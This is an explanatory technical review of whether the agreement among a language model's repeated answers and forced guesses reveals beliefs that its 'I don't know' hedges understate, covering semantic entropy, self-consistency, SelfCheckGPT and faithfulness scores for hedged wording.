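# Answer Agreement Behind "I Don't Know": Resampling and Forced Guesses as Evidence of What a Language Model Believes

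## The hedged reply and the answers behind it

A large language model generates text from statistical patterns in a very large body of writing. When asked a question, it sometimes expresses doubt instead of giving an answer. Researchers estimate how confident the model is by asking the question repeatedly and comparing the replies, which can differ because the model chooses words partly at random. They also reword the question to require an answer. A model can express doubt in its first reply even when nearly all the answers it gives on repeated asking are the same.

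An invented example shows the conflict. Someone asks a model for a minor painter's birth year 20 times, using the same wording each time, which is called resampling. They then add an instruction to give a best guess, which rules out "I don't know", and ask another 20 times. The answers to this second version are called forced guesses.

| Reply | Plain question | With "give your best guess" |
|---|---|---|
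| "I don't know" | 14 | 0 |
| "1931" | 5 | 17 |
| "1932" | 1 | 2 |
| "1930" | 0 | 1 |

Real models also show the opposite pattern. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to reply only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong, without hedging. The disagreement among the dates was the warning sign there, whereas in the painter example the model hedges even though its answers hardly vary.

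### How one model gives several answers

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. Given some text, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A program then draws one token at random, weighted by these probabilities. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, illustrate the procedure with the question of who directed *Fight Club*. The program may first draw "David". It then appends that token to the question and runs the model on the longer text, and the next draw may be "Fincher".

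The mixed replies about the painter can arise in the same way. Suppose the reply can start with either "I" or the first digits of a year. If the model samples "I", then "don't know" almost always follows, and if it samples "19", a date follows. One early draw can therefore determine whether the user sees doubt or a date, and a user who asks only once won't learn that the other reply was possible.

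The lottery has a setting, the temperature. The model first gives each token k a raw score x_k (a logit), and the program converts the scores into probabilities by the formula

p_k = exp(x_k / T) / Σ_i exp(x_i / T)

where T is the temperature and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. A T below 1 widens the gaps between likely and unlikely tokens, and as T approaches 0 the top token wins every draw. A T above 1 narrows the gaps. The effect on agreement is large. Treat each forced guess about the painter as a single token, with probabilities of 85%, 10% and 5% at T = 1. At T = 0.5 the share of "1931" rises to about 98%; at T = 2 it falls to about 63%. The model has the same training and the same scores in all three cases.

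Other settings can also change how often the guesses agree. Top-p sampling draws only from the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities together exceed a limit p. With p = 0.8, that set would contain only "1931", and all 20 guesses would agree. Keeling and Street suggest T = 1 and p = 1 as the settings that distort least, since they preserve the probabilities that the model learned in training. Anyone who reports that 17 of a model's 20 guesses agreed needs to report the settings too.

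### Calibration

Confidence is calibrated when it matches accuracy, so that answers held at 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. Kalai and colleagues explain this with a weather forecaster. When the forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it should rain about 70% of the time, and the same should hold for every other probability the forecaster gives.

Calibration is defined over many questions, so a model's answers about one painter cannot show whether it is calibrated. Testing this would require asking the question about thousands of painters, selecting those for whom 85% of the forced guesses agreed, and looking up the true dates. If the most common guess were right for about 85% of those painters, the agreement would be calibrated at that level.

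Even then, the score might be of little use for sorting answers. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) describes a model that assigns 60% confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its scores lack discrimination, the ability to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

### Four replies that look alike

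Asked about the painter, a model might reply in any of these ways:

- "Probably 1931, but I'm not certain."
- "I don't know."
- "I can't share personal details about individuals."
- "No record of the painter's birth survives."

None of the four replies gives a plain answer. "Probably 1931" is a hedged reply, meaning one that expresses doubt, but it names a year. "I don't know" is also hedged but offers no answer, which this report calls an abstention. The sentence about personal details is a policy refusal, which a model might give even about a painter whose dates it could recite. The remark about the missing record, if true, is the correct response to a question that has no known answer.

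Researchers define abstention differently. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues), a survey of the field, treats it as a spectrum. The survey counts "I can't answer, but I suppose it might be..." as partial abstention and includes refusals that protect human values. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) excludes policy refusals and focuses on questions that nobody could answer definitively as posed. It lists six kinds, including questions that have a false premise, have no agreed answer or omit a necessary detail. The benchmark uses a second language model to judge, yes or no, whether a reply abstains. That judge was right on 88% of a hand-labelled sample, but its "yes" does not distinguish "I don't know" from a correct objection to the question. Under the prompt in *I-CALM* (2026), a single response can both abstain and answer, because the model may write "I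 don't know" but must then give a best guess.

The distinctions matter because a forced guess means something different in each case. If a model refuses on policy grounds and then gives a date under pressure, we learn nothing about whether it was in doubt. In an example from Kirichenko and colleagues, a dog's owner reports that a vet prescribed 5 mg of a drug per kilogram and asks how much to give, without stating the dog's weight. A model forced to guess would have to assume a weight. It might well assume the same one every time, and the doses would then agree perfectly without being evidence of the right dose for this dog. Agreement after a hedge is interesting mainly when the question has an answer and the model gives doubt as its reason for withholding it.

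### Belief and knowledge

In the modest sense of "belief" used here, a model believes that the painter was born in 1931 to the extent that it is disposed to give that year, and to favour it over other years, when asked in different ways. This is a thin version of dispositionalism. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes the philosopher Stalnaker's version, in which believing something means being disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if it were true. The thin version leaves out desires and considers only answers.

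Some philosophers object to saying that a language model believes anything. *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) argues that a bare language model has no notion of truth or falsehood, properly speaking, because it cannot use those words in all the ways that people do. A reader can accept this and still ask whether the model's answers are consistent with one another. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) gives a practical reason to ask, which is that a measure of what a model believes might help people predict its outputs.

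In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested whether a single number, a supposed degree of belief, could predict a model's replies to different prompts about the same case. They used 500 cases in each of three areas: screening for kidney disease, the party game Werewolf, and forecasts of social science experiments. For each case they gave a model 16 prompts, some asking how likely an event was and others asking for a decision that depended on it. They inferred the number, between 0 and 1, from some of the replies and used it to predict the rest. For the strongest models, the predictions ranked the withheld replies correctly about 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models. "Belief" therefore seems to be a useful concept for predicting how strong models reply. But every prompt asked for a probability,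 a rating or a yes-or-no decision, so the result doesn't show whether "I don't know" depends on the same number.

A model can consistently produce a word without believing that it is the only correct answer. *The One-Word Census* (2026) collected one-word answers from 105 models asked to name an example of a category. For deserts, 99% of all the answers were "Sahara", and in 28 of 96 categories one word took at least 80%. The question had many correct answers, so favouring "Sahara" did not mean that the models believed the Gobi was not a desert. Nor were the models just repeating the most common word, since the winning answer was the most frequent one in ordinary text in only 14 categories. The definition above therefore requires a model to favour an answer across different ways of raising a question of fact. *Believe It or Not* (2025), a study of facts that researchers implant in models,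 applies a stricter standard by examining whether a belief generalises, whether it survives scrutiny and how the model represents it internally. Asking one question about a painter twenty times tests very little of this.

*Are language models rational?* (2024) treats knowledge as true belief with especially good support. If the painter was born in 1928, the model may firmly believe the year was 1931 and still not know it. *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (2021) prefers the word "belief" partly because knowledge requires more than belief.

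*Defining Knowledge* (2024) reviews the philosopher Sartwell's position that knowledge is just true belief. On his view, a lucky guess is not knowledge because it is not a belief, which has to sit within a system of other beliefs. By that standard, the forced answer "1931" would count as a belief only if it fit the model's other replies, such as those about when the painter left school or first exhibited.

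### Why a supervisor would want a signal without an answer key

Suppose an archivist uses the model to date several thousand painters whom no reference book covers. If the archivist accepts every "I don't know", the archive loses any correct dates the model would have given if forced to guess. Forcing a guess for every painter would capture those dates, but an unknown share of the guesses would be wrong, and the archivist has no true dates to check them against.

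A label-free signal is one that anyone can compute without the correct answers. Agreement among samples is the natural candidate, since it requires only more samples and a way to score them. The need extends well beyond questions about painters. Yona and colleagues point out that as models produce more sophisticated work, users find it harder to verify independently. The supervisor of a capable model is then in the same position as the archivist for much of the model's output.

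Such a supervisor might want to know whether the model has a favoured answer that its hedge hides, and whether that answer is correct. A signal could help with one of these questions but not the other.

### The argument in four premises

The inference from the painter's counts to the painter's birth year runs as follows.

1. The forced guesses come from the same state of the model that produced the hedge.
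2. The agreement among the guesses measures how strongly the model believes the answer.
3. The hedge reports less belief than that.
4. An answer that the model believes so strongly is likely to be true.

If all four hold, the painter was probably born in 1931, and the archivist may enter the date despite the 14 "I don't know" replies.

Premise 1 is needed because the two sets of replies answer different prompts. A model computes its probabilities from all the preceding text, and "give your best guess" adds to that text. The premise is that the added words bring out a preference for 1931 that was already there. The five replies of "1931" to the plain question are the obvious evidence for this, because that prompt did not demand a date. Many current models also write out a chain of thought before they answer, which complicates the comparison. When Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about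 a case several times and then asked for a probability, roughly half of the variation in the answers to the same case was associated with which chain of thought preceded the answer. A hedge and a guess from separate runs may therefore follow different reasoning.

Premise 2 turns a count into a degree of belief. Keeling and Street describe the usual step, in which researchers infer a confidence of around 95% if a model names Fincher in 95 of 100 trials. They doubt this inference. Even with undistorted settings, they argue, nobody has explained why a model's confidence should show up reliably in how often it gives an answer. They have in mind an inner state that causes the answers, so the count is at best indirect evidence of it. If belief is instead a disposition to answer, the count samples the belief directly, though only for the one prompt that the questioner used.

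Testing premise 3 requires inferring a degree of belief from the words "I don't know", which don't specify one. Yona and colleagues propose that an expression of uncertainty should mean that the model is likely to give a conflicting answer if asked again. On that reading, the hedge in the painter example understates a preference that holds in 17 of 20 guesses. But the same words could mean that the model's confidence is below the threshold it must reach to answer. With a threshold of 90%, a model that was 85% confident would abstain, and its hedge would not understate its confidence.

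Only premise 4 is about the world. The others are about the model, and they could all be true even if the painter was born in 1928. The archivist would then be right that the hedge concealed a firm belief but would still enter the wrong date. If premise 1 fails, the archivist learns even less, because the 17 matching guesses answer a different question and are not evidence about the original "I don't know".

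## Measuring agreement among repeated answers

Seventeen of the 20 forced guesses about the painter were "1931". Premise 2 treats such agreement as a measure of belief, so researchers need a rule for scoring it. Three measures are in common use: the share of the most common answer, the share of samples that don't contradict a given answer, and semantic entropy. None of them requires knowing the correct answer, but they can give conflicting results for the same replies, especially when some are "I don't know".

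### The share of the most common answer

The simplest rule is to count. If n_a of a model's N answers carry the meaning a, then

answer concentration = max_a (n_a / N)

The forced guesses have an answer concentration of 17/20, or 85%. Wang and colleagues introduced this way of pooling answers in 2022, under the name self-consistency, to make models more accurate on multi-step problems. They sampled several chains of thought for the same problem and kept the most common final answer. That answer's share of the samples can serve as a confidence score.

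Agreement is easy to count on multiple-choice questions, because two replies agree if they pick the same option. In *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured agreement this way for OLMo 2, a family of models whose training data is public. On questions about events after the models' release, answer concentration was 71 to 80%, while accuracy was 33 to 44%. Ye and colleagues had first removed every question that any of the models could answer in open-ended form, which probably widened the gap between concentration and accuracy.

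The share of guesses that give the most common answer does not measure how the other guesses are spread. A model scores 50% if it splits 20 guesses evenly between 1931 and 1932, and also if it gives 1931 ten times and ten other years once each, although these are different kinds of uncertainty.

### Contradictions of a given answer

A user often has one reply in hand and wants to know whether to trust it. Manakul, Liusie and Gales designed SelfCheckGPT (2023) for this situation. It draws further samples from the same model and checks whether they conflict with the original reply. In its simplest form the score for an answer a is

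support(a) = 1 − (number of samples that contradict a) / N

Three of the 20 forced guesses contradict "1931", so its support is 85%, the same as the answer concentration. The two scores can differ when replies contain more than one fact. If the original reply gives a year and a town, a sample that gives only the year does not contradict it. Contradiction checks therefore suit long passages, which a program can test sentence by sentence.

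The versions of SelfCheckGPT differ in how they detect a conflict. One uses a natural language inference classifier, a small model trained to decide whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, used a version that compares word patterns instead. It computes L, the average negative log-likelihood of the original reply under the word patterns of the samples, and converts it to a score of 1 − exp(−L). Datta and colleagues write that a higher score means greater consistency, but their formula implies the opposite, because both L and the score rise as the reply becomes less like the samples.

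### Semantic entropy

Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is. A naive version, computed over exact wordings, would treat "France's capital is Paris" and "Paris is France's capital" as two different answers. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, proposed computing entropy over meanings instead. The procedure is:

1. Sample M replies to the question.
2. Group the replies that mean the same thing. Two replies belong together if, given the question, each entails the other. The program takes the replies in turn and compares each with one member of every existing group. A reply that matches no group starts a new one.
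3. Estimate the probability p(c) of each group c, and compute

SE = − Σ_c p(c) ln p(c)

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The result is zero if all the replies fall into one group and at its maximum, ln M, if no two replies share a meaning. Kuhn and colleagues illustrate the effect of grouping with a model that answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy over wordings is 0.94 nats. Grouping the two Paris replies, which have a combined probability of 0.9, lowers it to 0.33 nats.

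The program can estimate a group's probability from the model's token probabilities. It multiplies the token probabilities within each sampled reply, adds up the results for each group and rescales the totals to sum to one. Each extra token makes the product smaller, so long replies would count for less than short ones. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, correct for this by averaging the log-probability over the tokens, a practice they admit has little theoretical justification.

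Alternatively, the program can estimate each group's probability as its share of the samples, p(c) = n_c / M. Farquhar and colleagues call this method discrete semantic entropy. It needs only the text of the answers, which matters because many providers do not release token probabilities. It also works better with chains of thought, because counting final answers averages over the chains, while the token probability of "1931" depends on the chain that precedes it. The painter figures below all use counts.

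Scores from different papers may not be comparable. Kuhn and colleagues' formula for estimating entropy from samples averages −ln p(c) over the groups found, weighting each group equally, while Farquhar and colleagues weight each group by its probability. For five replies of "1931" and one of "1932", the equal weighting would give 0.99 nats and the probability weighting 0.45.

Researchers also disagree somewhat about what semantic entropy means. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) objects that Kuhn and colleagues introduced it "without proper theoretical grounding", and derives it from measures long used for classifiers. Under that derivation, semantic entropy estimates aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from variety in the outcomes themselves rather than from missing information. Farquhar and colleagues do not separate the two kinds.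 But a model asked to name any desert could vary its answers without lacking any knowledge, so high entropy is a sign of doubt only when the question has a single answer.

### What the original experiments found

To test an uncertainty score, researchers usually compute its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a score indicating more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A useless score has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUROC of 1. Researchers need to know the correct answers to run this test, but not to compute the uncertainty score.

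Kuhn and colleagues sampled ten answers per question from versions of the open model OPT with up to 30 billion parameters. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, and 0.77 on CoQA, where the model answers from a supplied passage. Much of the signal came from the number of different answers. On TriviaQA, the largest model tested gave an average of 3.89 distinct answers when it was wrong and 1.89 when it was right, and this count alone had an AUROC of 0.79. On CoQA, the count had an AUROC of 0.66.

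The larger study by Farquhar and colleagues, published in *Nature*, tested six open models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families. The models answered 400 questions from each of five sets, which covered trivia, general knowledge, biology, search queries and arithmetic word problems. The researchers left out the supporting passages because the models made too few mistakes to study when they had them. For each question, they drew ten samples to compute the entropy and one low-temperature answer to mark as right or wrong.

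| Score | Mean AUROC over 30 model and dataset pairs |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| P(True): the model judges its own answer after seeing labelled examples | 0.698 |
| Entropy over wordings | 0.691 |
| Classifier trained on the model's internal activations | 0.687 |

The count-based version performed about as well as the one based on token probabilities. Farquhar and colleagues also used the count-based version to check short biographies that GPT-4 wrote about 21 people. They split the biographies into 150 factual claims, 45 of them false, and wrote questions that each claim would answer. Semantic entropy again had a higher AUROC than both P(True) and asking GPT-4 whether a claim was likely to be true. P(True) did slightly better only if the user discarded more than a fifth of the claims.

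Farquhar and colleagues designed the measure to catch confabulations, which are wrong answers that are also arbitrary, meaning that another random draw would have produced a different answer. It is not meant to catch an error that the model repeats every time. The experiments also used models from 2023, which were much weaker than those of 2026. Except for GPT-4, these models rarely declined to answer in the experiments.

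### Where "I don't know" goes

The painter's case is harder because the model abstains in 14 of its 20 replies to the plain question. A researcher must decide how to treat those 14 abstentions before computing anything.

| Replies counted | Most common reply | Support for "1931" | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question, all 20 | "I don't know", 70% | 95% | 0.75 nats |
| Plain question, 14 abstentions dropped | "1931", 83% | 83% | 0.45 nats |
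| Forced guesses, all 20 | "1931", 85% | 85% | 0.52 nats |

If the abstentions stay in, "I don't know" is the most common reply, and self-consistency would return it as the model's answer with 70% confidence. The contradiction score for "1931" is 95%, because only the single "1932" contradicts it. "I don't know" doesn't contradict any year, so abstentions in effect count as support. A model that abstained 19 times and said "1932" once would get 100% support for "1932".

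Semantic entropy mixes two kinds of variation, in whether the model answers and in what it answers. If q is the share of abstentions and they form their own group, the entropy splits exactly into

SE = h(q) + (1 − q) × SE(answers only)

where h(q) = −q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q). For the painter, h(0.7) is 0.61 and the second term is 0.3 × 0.45, or about 0.14. So roughly four fifths of the 0.75 nats comes from the model's wavering between answering and abstaining. Very little of it concerns the year.

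The term h(q) shrinks again as abstentions approach 100%. With 19 abstentions and one "1931", the entropy is 0.20 nats, lower than for the forced guesses. With 20 abstentions it is zero, the same as for a model that answers "1931" every time, so a program that uses low entropy as a measure of confidence would rate the two models as equally confident.

A related problem affects per-token entropy, which measures how spread out the model's probabilities are at each token of a single reply. Mason and Anand (2026) point out in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* that models trained to decline unanswerable questions have low per-token entropy both when they say "I don't know" and when they give confident correct answers. They add that per-token entropy becomes less useful for detecting fabrication as training makes models more willing to admit ignorance.

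GPT-4 declined to answer some of the biography questions, so Farquhar and colleagues set the entropy to its maximum whenever more than half of the answers contained "not available", "not provided", "unknown" or "unclear". The painter's "I don't know" contains none of these strings, so it would not trigger the rule. Adding "I don't know" to the list would raise the score for the plain question from 0.75 nats to the maximum for 20 samples, which is ln 20, or about 3.0.

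That rule makes sense for a supervisor who wants to catch unreliable claims, but it cannot show whether a hedge understates what the model believes, because using it means assuming that the hedge is accurate. Dropping the abstentions means assuming that they carry no information. A researcher can avoid both assumptions by reporting the abstention rate separately from the agreement among the remaining answers. The painter's result would then be 70% abstentions, with "1931" in 83% of the remaining answers.

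### How many samples are enough

The 83% comes from only six answers. For 5 out of 6, the 95% Wilson interval, a standard range for estimating an unknown proportion, is about 44% to 97%. The model might therefore name 1931 in nearly all of the replies that give a year, or in less than half of them. For 17 out of 20, the interval is about 64% to 95%, which is still wide but excludes an even split.

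Choosing the most common answer after looking at the samples creates another problem, because some answer will always be the most common, even if the model favors none. If a model were equally likely to answer 1931 or 1932, one of the two years would appear at least five times in about 22% of six-answer samples, but at least 17 times in only about 0.3% of 20-answer samples.

Even perfect agreement among a few samples leaves the true share of matching answers uncertain. Ten matching answers out of ten are compatible with a true share as low as 72%, and five out of five with one as low as 57%. Estimating a share near 85% to within five percentage points requires roughly 200 samples.

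Small samples also make count-based entropy too low on average, because answers that haven't come up yet contribute nothing. This helps explain why the forced guesses in the painter's table have higher entropy than the six answers, even though their answer concentration is also higher, 85% against 83%. The single "1930" adds 0.15 nats to the entropy of the forced guesses, and a year that the model names one time in 20 would be absent from six answers about 74% of the time. A common approximate correction adds (K − 1) / (2N), where K is the number of groups found and N the number of answers. It raises the entropy to 0.53 nats for the six answers and 0.57 for the forced guesses, a difference too small to interpret.

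Kuhn and colleagues nevertheless found that fewer than 20 samples were often enough. They tested how well the score sorted thousands of questions, and much of the random error in individual scores averages out over that many. This averaging doesn't help an archivist deciding whether to enter one painter's date.

### Errors in grouping

All of this assumes that the program groups the replies correctly. When Kuhn and colleagues checked 300 generated answers by hand, their entailment classifier had correctly judged whether answers meant the same thing 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA and 95.5% on CoQA. Grouping mistakes can raise or lower the entropy.

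Dates are a particular problem because two answers can agree but differ in precision. When Farquhar and colleagues asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, some samples said 1998 and others 1 October 1998. The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the two-way rule put them in separate groups and the method wrongly flagged a confabulation. In the painter example, if eight of the 17 guesses of "1931" also gave the same day and month, the groups would be 9, 8, 2 and 1. The entropy would rise from 0.52 to 1.11 nats, even though all 17 guesses would still give the same year.

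A looser rule can fix this, but it can also group answers that contradict each other. For the biographies, Farquhar and colleagues grouped two answers if at least one entailed the other and neither contradicted the other. This rule would put "1931" and "12 May 1931" together. But if "1931" comes first and the program compares each new reply only with the first member of a group, the contradictory replies "12 May 1931" and "3 June 1931" would both join that group.

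Datta and colleagues converted each reply into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and grouped replies whose lists had a cosine similarity above 0.75, instead of using entailment. They chose this method because it works across languages. It looks risky for birth years, since two sentences that differ in a single digit may well pass the threshold. If "1930", "1931" and "1932" were all grouped together, the entropy would be zero and the program would report perfect agreement.

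The right way to group answers depends on how they will be used. For an archive that records only years, the day and month are irrelevant, so it is safest to extract and compare only the years from the replies. Grouping by entailment is more useful for answers that no simple program can reduce to a standard form.

### Temperature and cost

Temperature affects entropy as well as answer concentration. If each forced guess is again a single token, the entropy is 0.52 nats at a temperature of 1, 0.09 at 0.5 and 0.91 at 2. Under a fixed cut-off, such as trusting any answer with entropy below 0.3 nats, the painter's date would be accepted at a temperature of 0.5 but rejected at 1 or 2.

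Published advice on sampling settings differs. In the TriviaQA experiments by Kuhn and colleagues, a temperature of 0.5 gave the best AUROC. Raising the temperature made the answers more varied but less accurate. Farquhar and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1 and did not find the method particularly sensitive to such details. They also used top-p sampling with p = 0.9. In the painter example, this would eliminate "1930" and reduce the entropy from 0.52 to about 0.34.

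These findings are compatible because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, and a change of temperature can shift every question's entropy while leaving the order mostly intact. That order is enough to decide which of several thousand dates to check first. If entropy is supposed to express a degree of belief, though, the temperature becomes part of the definition, and choosing the temperature at which entropy best predicts accuracy would tune the supposed belief to the answer key.

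Generating the samples takes most of the computation. Twenty replies for each of 3,000 painters means 60,000 replies, and each takes more computation if the model reasons at length first. Grouping the replies takes much less. Twenty replies require at most 190 comparisons, usually far fewer because the program checks only one member of each group, and the classifier that Kuhn and colleagues used had only 1.5 billion parameters. Long texts require many more samples. For each claim in the biographies, Farquhar and colleagues generated six questions and three new answers to each, or 2,700 answers for 150 claims. Per-token entropy needs only one reply and added about 2.4% overhead to generation in the tests by Mason and Anand, but it requires access to the model's probabilities.

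### Comparisons from 2026

More recent comparisons have been less favourable to semantic entropy. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) tested six detection methods on 600 responses from four small models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, drawing five samples per question. Correct answers had slightly higher entropy than wrong ones, the reverse of the expected pattern. Cherif suggests that the models' wrong answers converged on popular misconceptions, while their correct answers varied in phrasing. If only the phrasing varied, grouping the answers correctly by meaning should have removed the variation, so grouping errors may partly explain the result.

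Cherif reversed the entropy scores before reporting the results. This required knowing the correct answers, so the reversed score is no longer label-free. The reversal also made the results worse for the largest model, Qwen2.5-3B, whose AUROC was 0.307 on one set of questions and 0.385 on another. With the original scores, it would have been 0.693 and 0.615. The best method overall was asking the model to rate its own answer (0.688), followed by measuring the overlap between claims in different samples (0.638), which Cherif calls self-consistency although it is not a majority share. With only 50 questions per set and a single run, this is weak evidence against semantic entropy in general, but it does show that low entropy need not mean a more reliable answer, even on average.

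Datta and colleagues tested larger models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, in up to five languages. Detectors that read a model's internal activations outperformed both SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy, contrary to what Farquhar and colleagues had found for a similar detector. Some of the difference may be due to the amount of training data, since Datta and colleagues trained each detector on about 2,000 questions with known answers, compared with 400 in the earlier study. Their detectors did poorly on a language missing from the training data, and the detector Farquhar and colleagues tested also did worse on unfamiliar kinds of question. The archivist would have to train such a detector on better-documented painters and hope that it still worked on the obscure ones.

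## When the wording is less sure than the samples

Premise 3 is that a model's hedge expresses less belief than its repeated answers show. To compare the two, a researcher has to score a hedge such as "I'm not sure, perhaps 1931" on the same scale as the agreement among those answers, which runs from 0 to 1. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, proposed a way to do this, and several later studies have adapted it.

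### Scoring a single hedge

The decisiveness of a claim is the probability that a reader would give it from the wording of the reply alone. "The painter was born in 1931" might have a decisiveness of 1.0, and "I'm not sure, perhaps 1931" a decisiveness of 0.4. The model's confidence in the claim is the share of its resampled answers that do not contradict it. Faithfulness is one minus the gap between the two numbers, averaged over the n claims in a reply:

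faithfulness = 1 − (1/n) Σ_i |decisiveness_i − confidence_i|

Suppose the model replies "I'm not sure, perhaps 1931" and 85% of its samples agree on 1931. If the wording conveys a confidence of 0.4, the gap between wording and samples is 0.45, and the reply scores 1 − 0.45 = 0.55.

A reply can also get a faithfulness score of 0.55 by sounding too sure. If it gives "1931" without hedging when only 55% of the model's samples agree, the gap is again 0.45, but this time hedging is missing rather than unnecessary. Only unnecessary hedging supports premise 3, so a low score is evidence that a model believes more than its wording conveys only if the wording is less sure than the samples.

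The choice of samples matters too. The 85% comes from the forced guesses, but the definition is based on resampling the original question. In the painter example, support for 1931 under the plain question is 95% if abstentions are included and 83% if they are excluded. The same hedge would score 0.45 or 0.57.

A second language model scores the replies. Yona and colleagues had Gemini Ultra extract the claim from each reply and rate its decisiveness. To check the ratings, they inserted phrases such as "highly likely" into 100 answers and compared the resulting ratings with a survey of the probabilities people attach to those phrases. The two generally agreed. In *MetaFaith*, Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025) ran a similar check on 300 answers and found that the original scoring method had a correlation of only 0.21 with human ratings, compared with 0.67 for their own version. Even 0.67 leaves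 more than half of the variation in the human ratings unexplained, so any single decisiveness score is rough.

Faithfulness also differs from calibration because it compares the wording with the model's samples, not with the facts. Yona and colleagues give the example of a model that has learned a falsehood from conspiracy channels and is very confident in it. Faithful wording would state the falsehood flatly, even though calibrated wording would hedge it. A perfectly faithful model could therefore still give the archivist the wrong date without hedging.

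### The averaged score

A simple mean over many questions is a misleading way to compare models. A model that never hedges has a decisiveness of 1 on every answer, so its mean faithfulness equals its mean confidence. If its samples agree 80% of the time on average, it scores 0.8 without ever adjusting its wording.

Conditional mean faithful generation, or cMFG, removes this advantage. The researcher sorts the answers into ten bins by confidence, computes the mean faithfulness in each bin and gives every bin equal weight. A model that never hedges then scores about 0.95 in the top bin, about 0.05 in the bottom one and 0.5 overall.

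Yona and colleagues treat 0.5 as the baseline for wording that ignores confidence. They mention two strategies that would score 0.5, which are always answering decisively and answering at a random level of decisiveness. The first claim is correct, but the second holds only for some kinds of randomness, and other uninformative strategies do much better. If every answer has the same decisiveness d, and the bins cover the whole range of confidence, then

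cMFG = 1 − [d² + (1 − d)²] / 2

This equals 0.5 when d is 1 and 0.75 when d is 0.5.

| How the model words its answers | cMFG |
|---|---|
| Always certain (decisiveness 1) | 0.50 |
| Certain or wholly doubtful, at random | 0.50 |
| Any decisiveness from 0 to 1, at random | 0.67 |
| The same "maybe" every time (decisiveness 0.5) | 0.75 |
| Decisiveness equal to confidence | 1.00 |

A model could therefore raise its score from 0.5 to 0.75 by putting the same "maybe" in front of every answer. A score in that range shows that the model no longer always sounds certain, but only a correlation between decisiveness and confidence would show that it hedges the answers it is less confident in.

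### Results from ordinary chat models

The 2024 study used 932 questions from PopQA, which covers many obscure people and works, and a similar set of unambiguous search queries from Natural Questions. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three sizes of Gemini, all now outdated, answered them. Each model gave one answer per question without random sampling, and Yona and colleagues then drew 20 samples to estimate its confidence in that answer.

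When the prompt did not mention uncertainty, none of the models hedged, and the scores ranged from 0.52 to 0.57. An instruction to hedge uncertain answers raised Gemini Ultra to 0.70 on PopQA, the best result in the study, and GPT-4 to 0.58. Adding four worked examples raised GPT-4 to 0.63 but lowered Gemini Ultra to 0.53. Even the best score is lower than a model would get by always saying "maybe". Yona and colleagues plotted decisiveness against confidence for two of the best-scoring combinations and found only a weak correlation.

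Some of their examples show that a prompt can change the wording of an answer without changing the answer itself. Asked who produced the film *No Clue*, a model first answered "Carl Bessai" without qualification. With the worked examples in the prompt, it named Bessai again but added that it wasn't certain. For *The Dress*, however, the hedged reply named a different screenwriter than the unhedged reply did. So when a change of prompt adds a hedge, the answer may stay the same or change too.

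MetaFaith extended the test to 16 models and ten datasets, which included mathematics, science and common sense. Without an uncertainty instruction, the models' average scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.54. Liu and colleagues then tried four uncertainty instructions. None worked best everywhere, but choosing the best prompt for each model and dataset raised the range to 0.50 to 0.62. Average decisiveness and average confidence had a statistically significant correlation across datasets for only two of the 16 models.

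Averages as low as 0.36 are hard to interpret. A model that always sounds certain should score 0.5 if all ten bins contain answers, so some bins may have been empty. Liu and colleagues also used beam search to collect the 20 replies they used to estimate confidence. Beam search keeps the most probable continuations instead of drawing them at random, so agreement among these replies may differ from agreement under ordinary resampling.

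The best results in MetaFaith came from prompts that described the model as good at sensing its own uncertainty and gave it examples of hedging language. On PopQA, these prompts raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 0.57 to 0.75, Gemini 2.0 Flash's from 0.60 to 0.73 and Llama 3.1 70B's from 0.53 to as much as 0.74. GPT-4o-mini reached 0.69 with only the hedging language, so much of its gain did not depend on the description. Human judges preferred the resulting replies to those from a simple uncertainty instruction 83% of the time. But none of these scores exceeds 0.75, so they could reflect more hedging overall as well as better-placed hedging.

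### A private meaning for "perhaps"

All of these scores assume that a model's hedges mean what people would take them to mean. A model might instead use "perhaps" only when about 90% of its samples agree. People would think the hedge was unnecessary, but anyone who knew how the model used the word could work out its confidence.

In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested this possibility with 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 datasets. They asked the models to use at most one hedge per sentence when uncertain. For each phrase that appeared at least ten times, they averaged the model's confidence in the sentences containing it. They treated the absence of a hedge as another phrase.

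Each phrase's meaning was fairly stable within a dataset but less so between datasets. For GPT-5, a phrase's average confidence in one part of a dataset differed from the confidence of individual sentences by an average of 0.11 in the rest of that dataset and 0.26 in other datasets. The phrases were also similar in meaning. Within a dataset, the standard deviation of their averages was 16% of the mean for GPT-5 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

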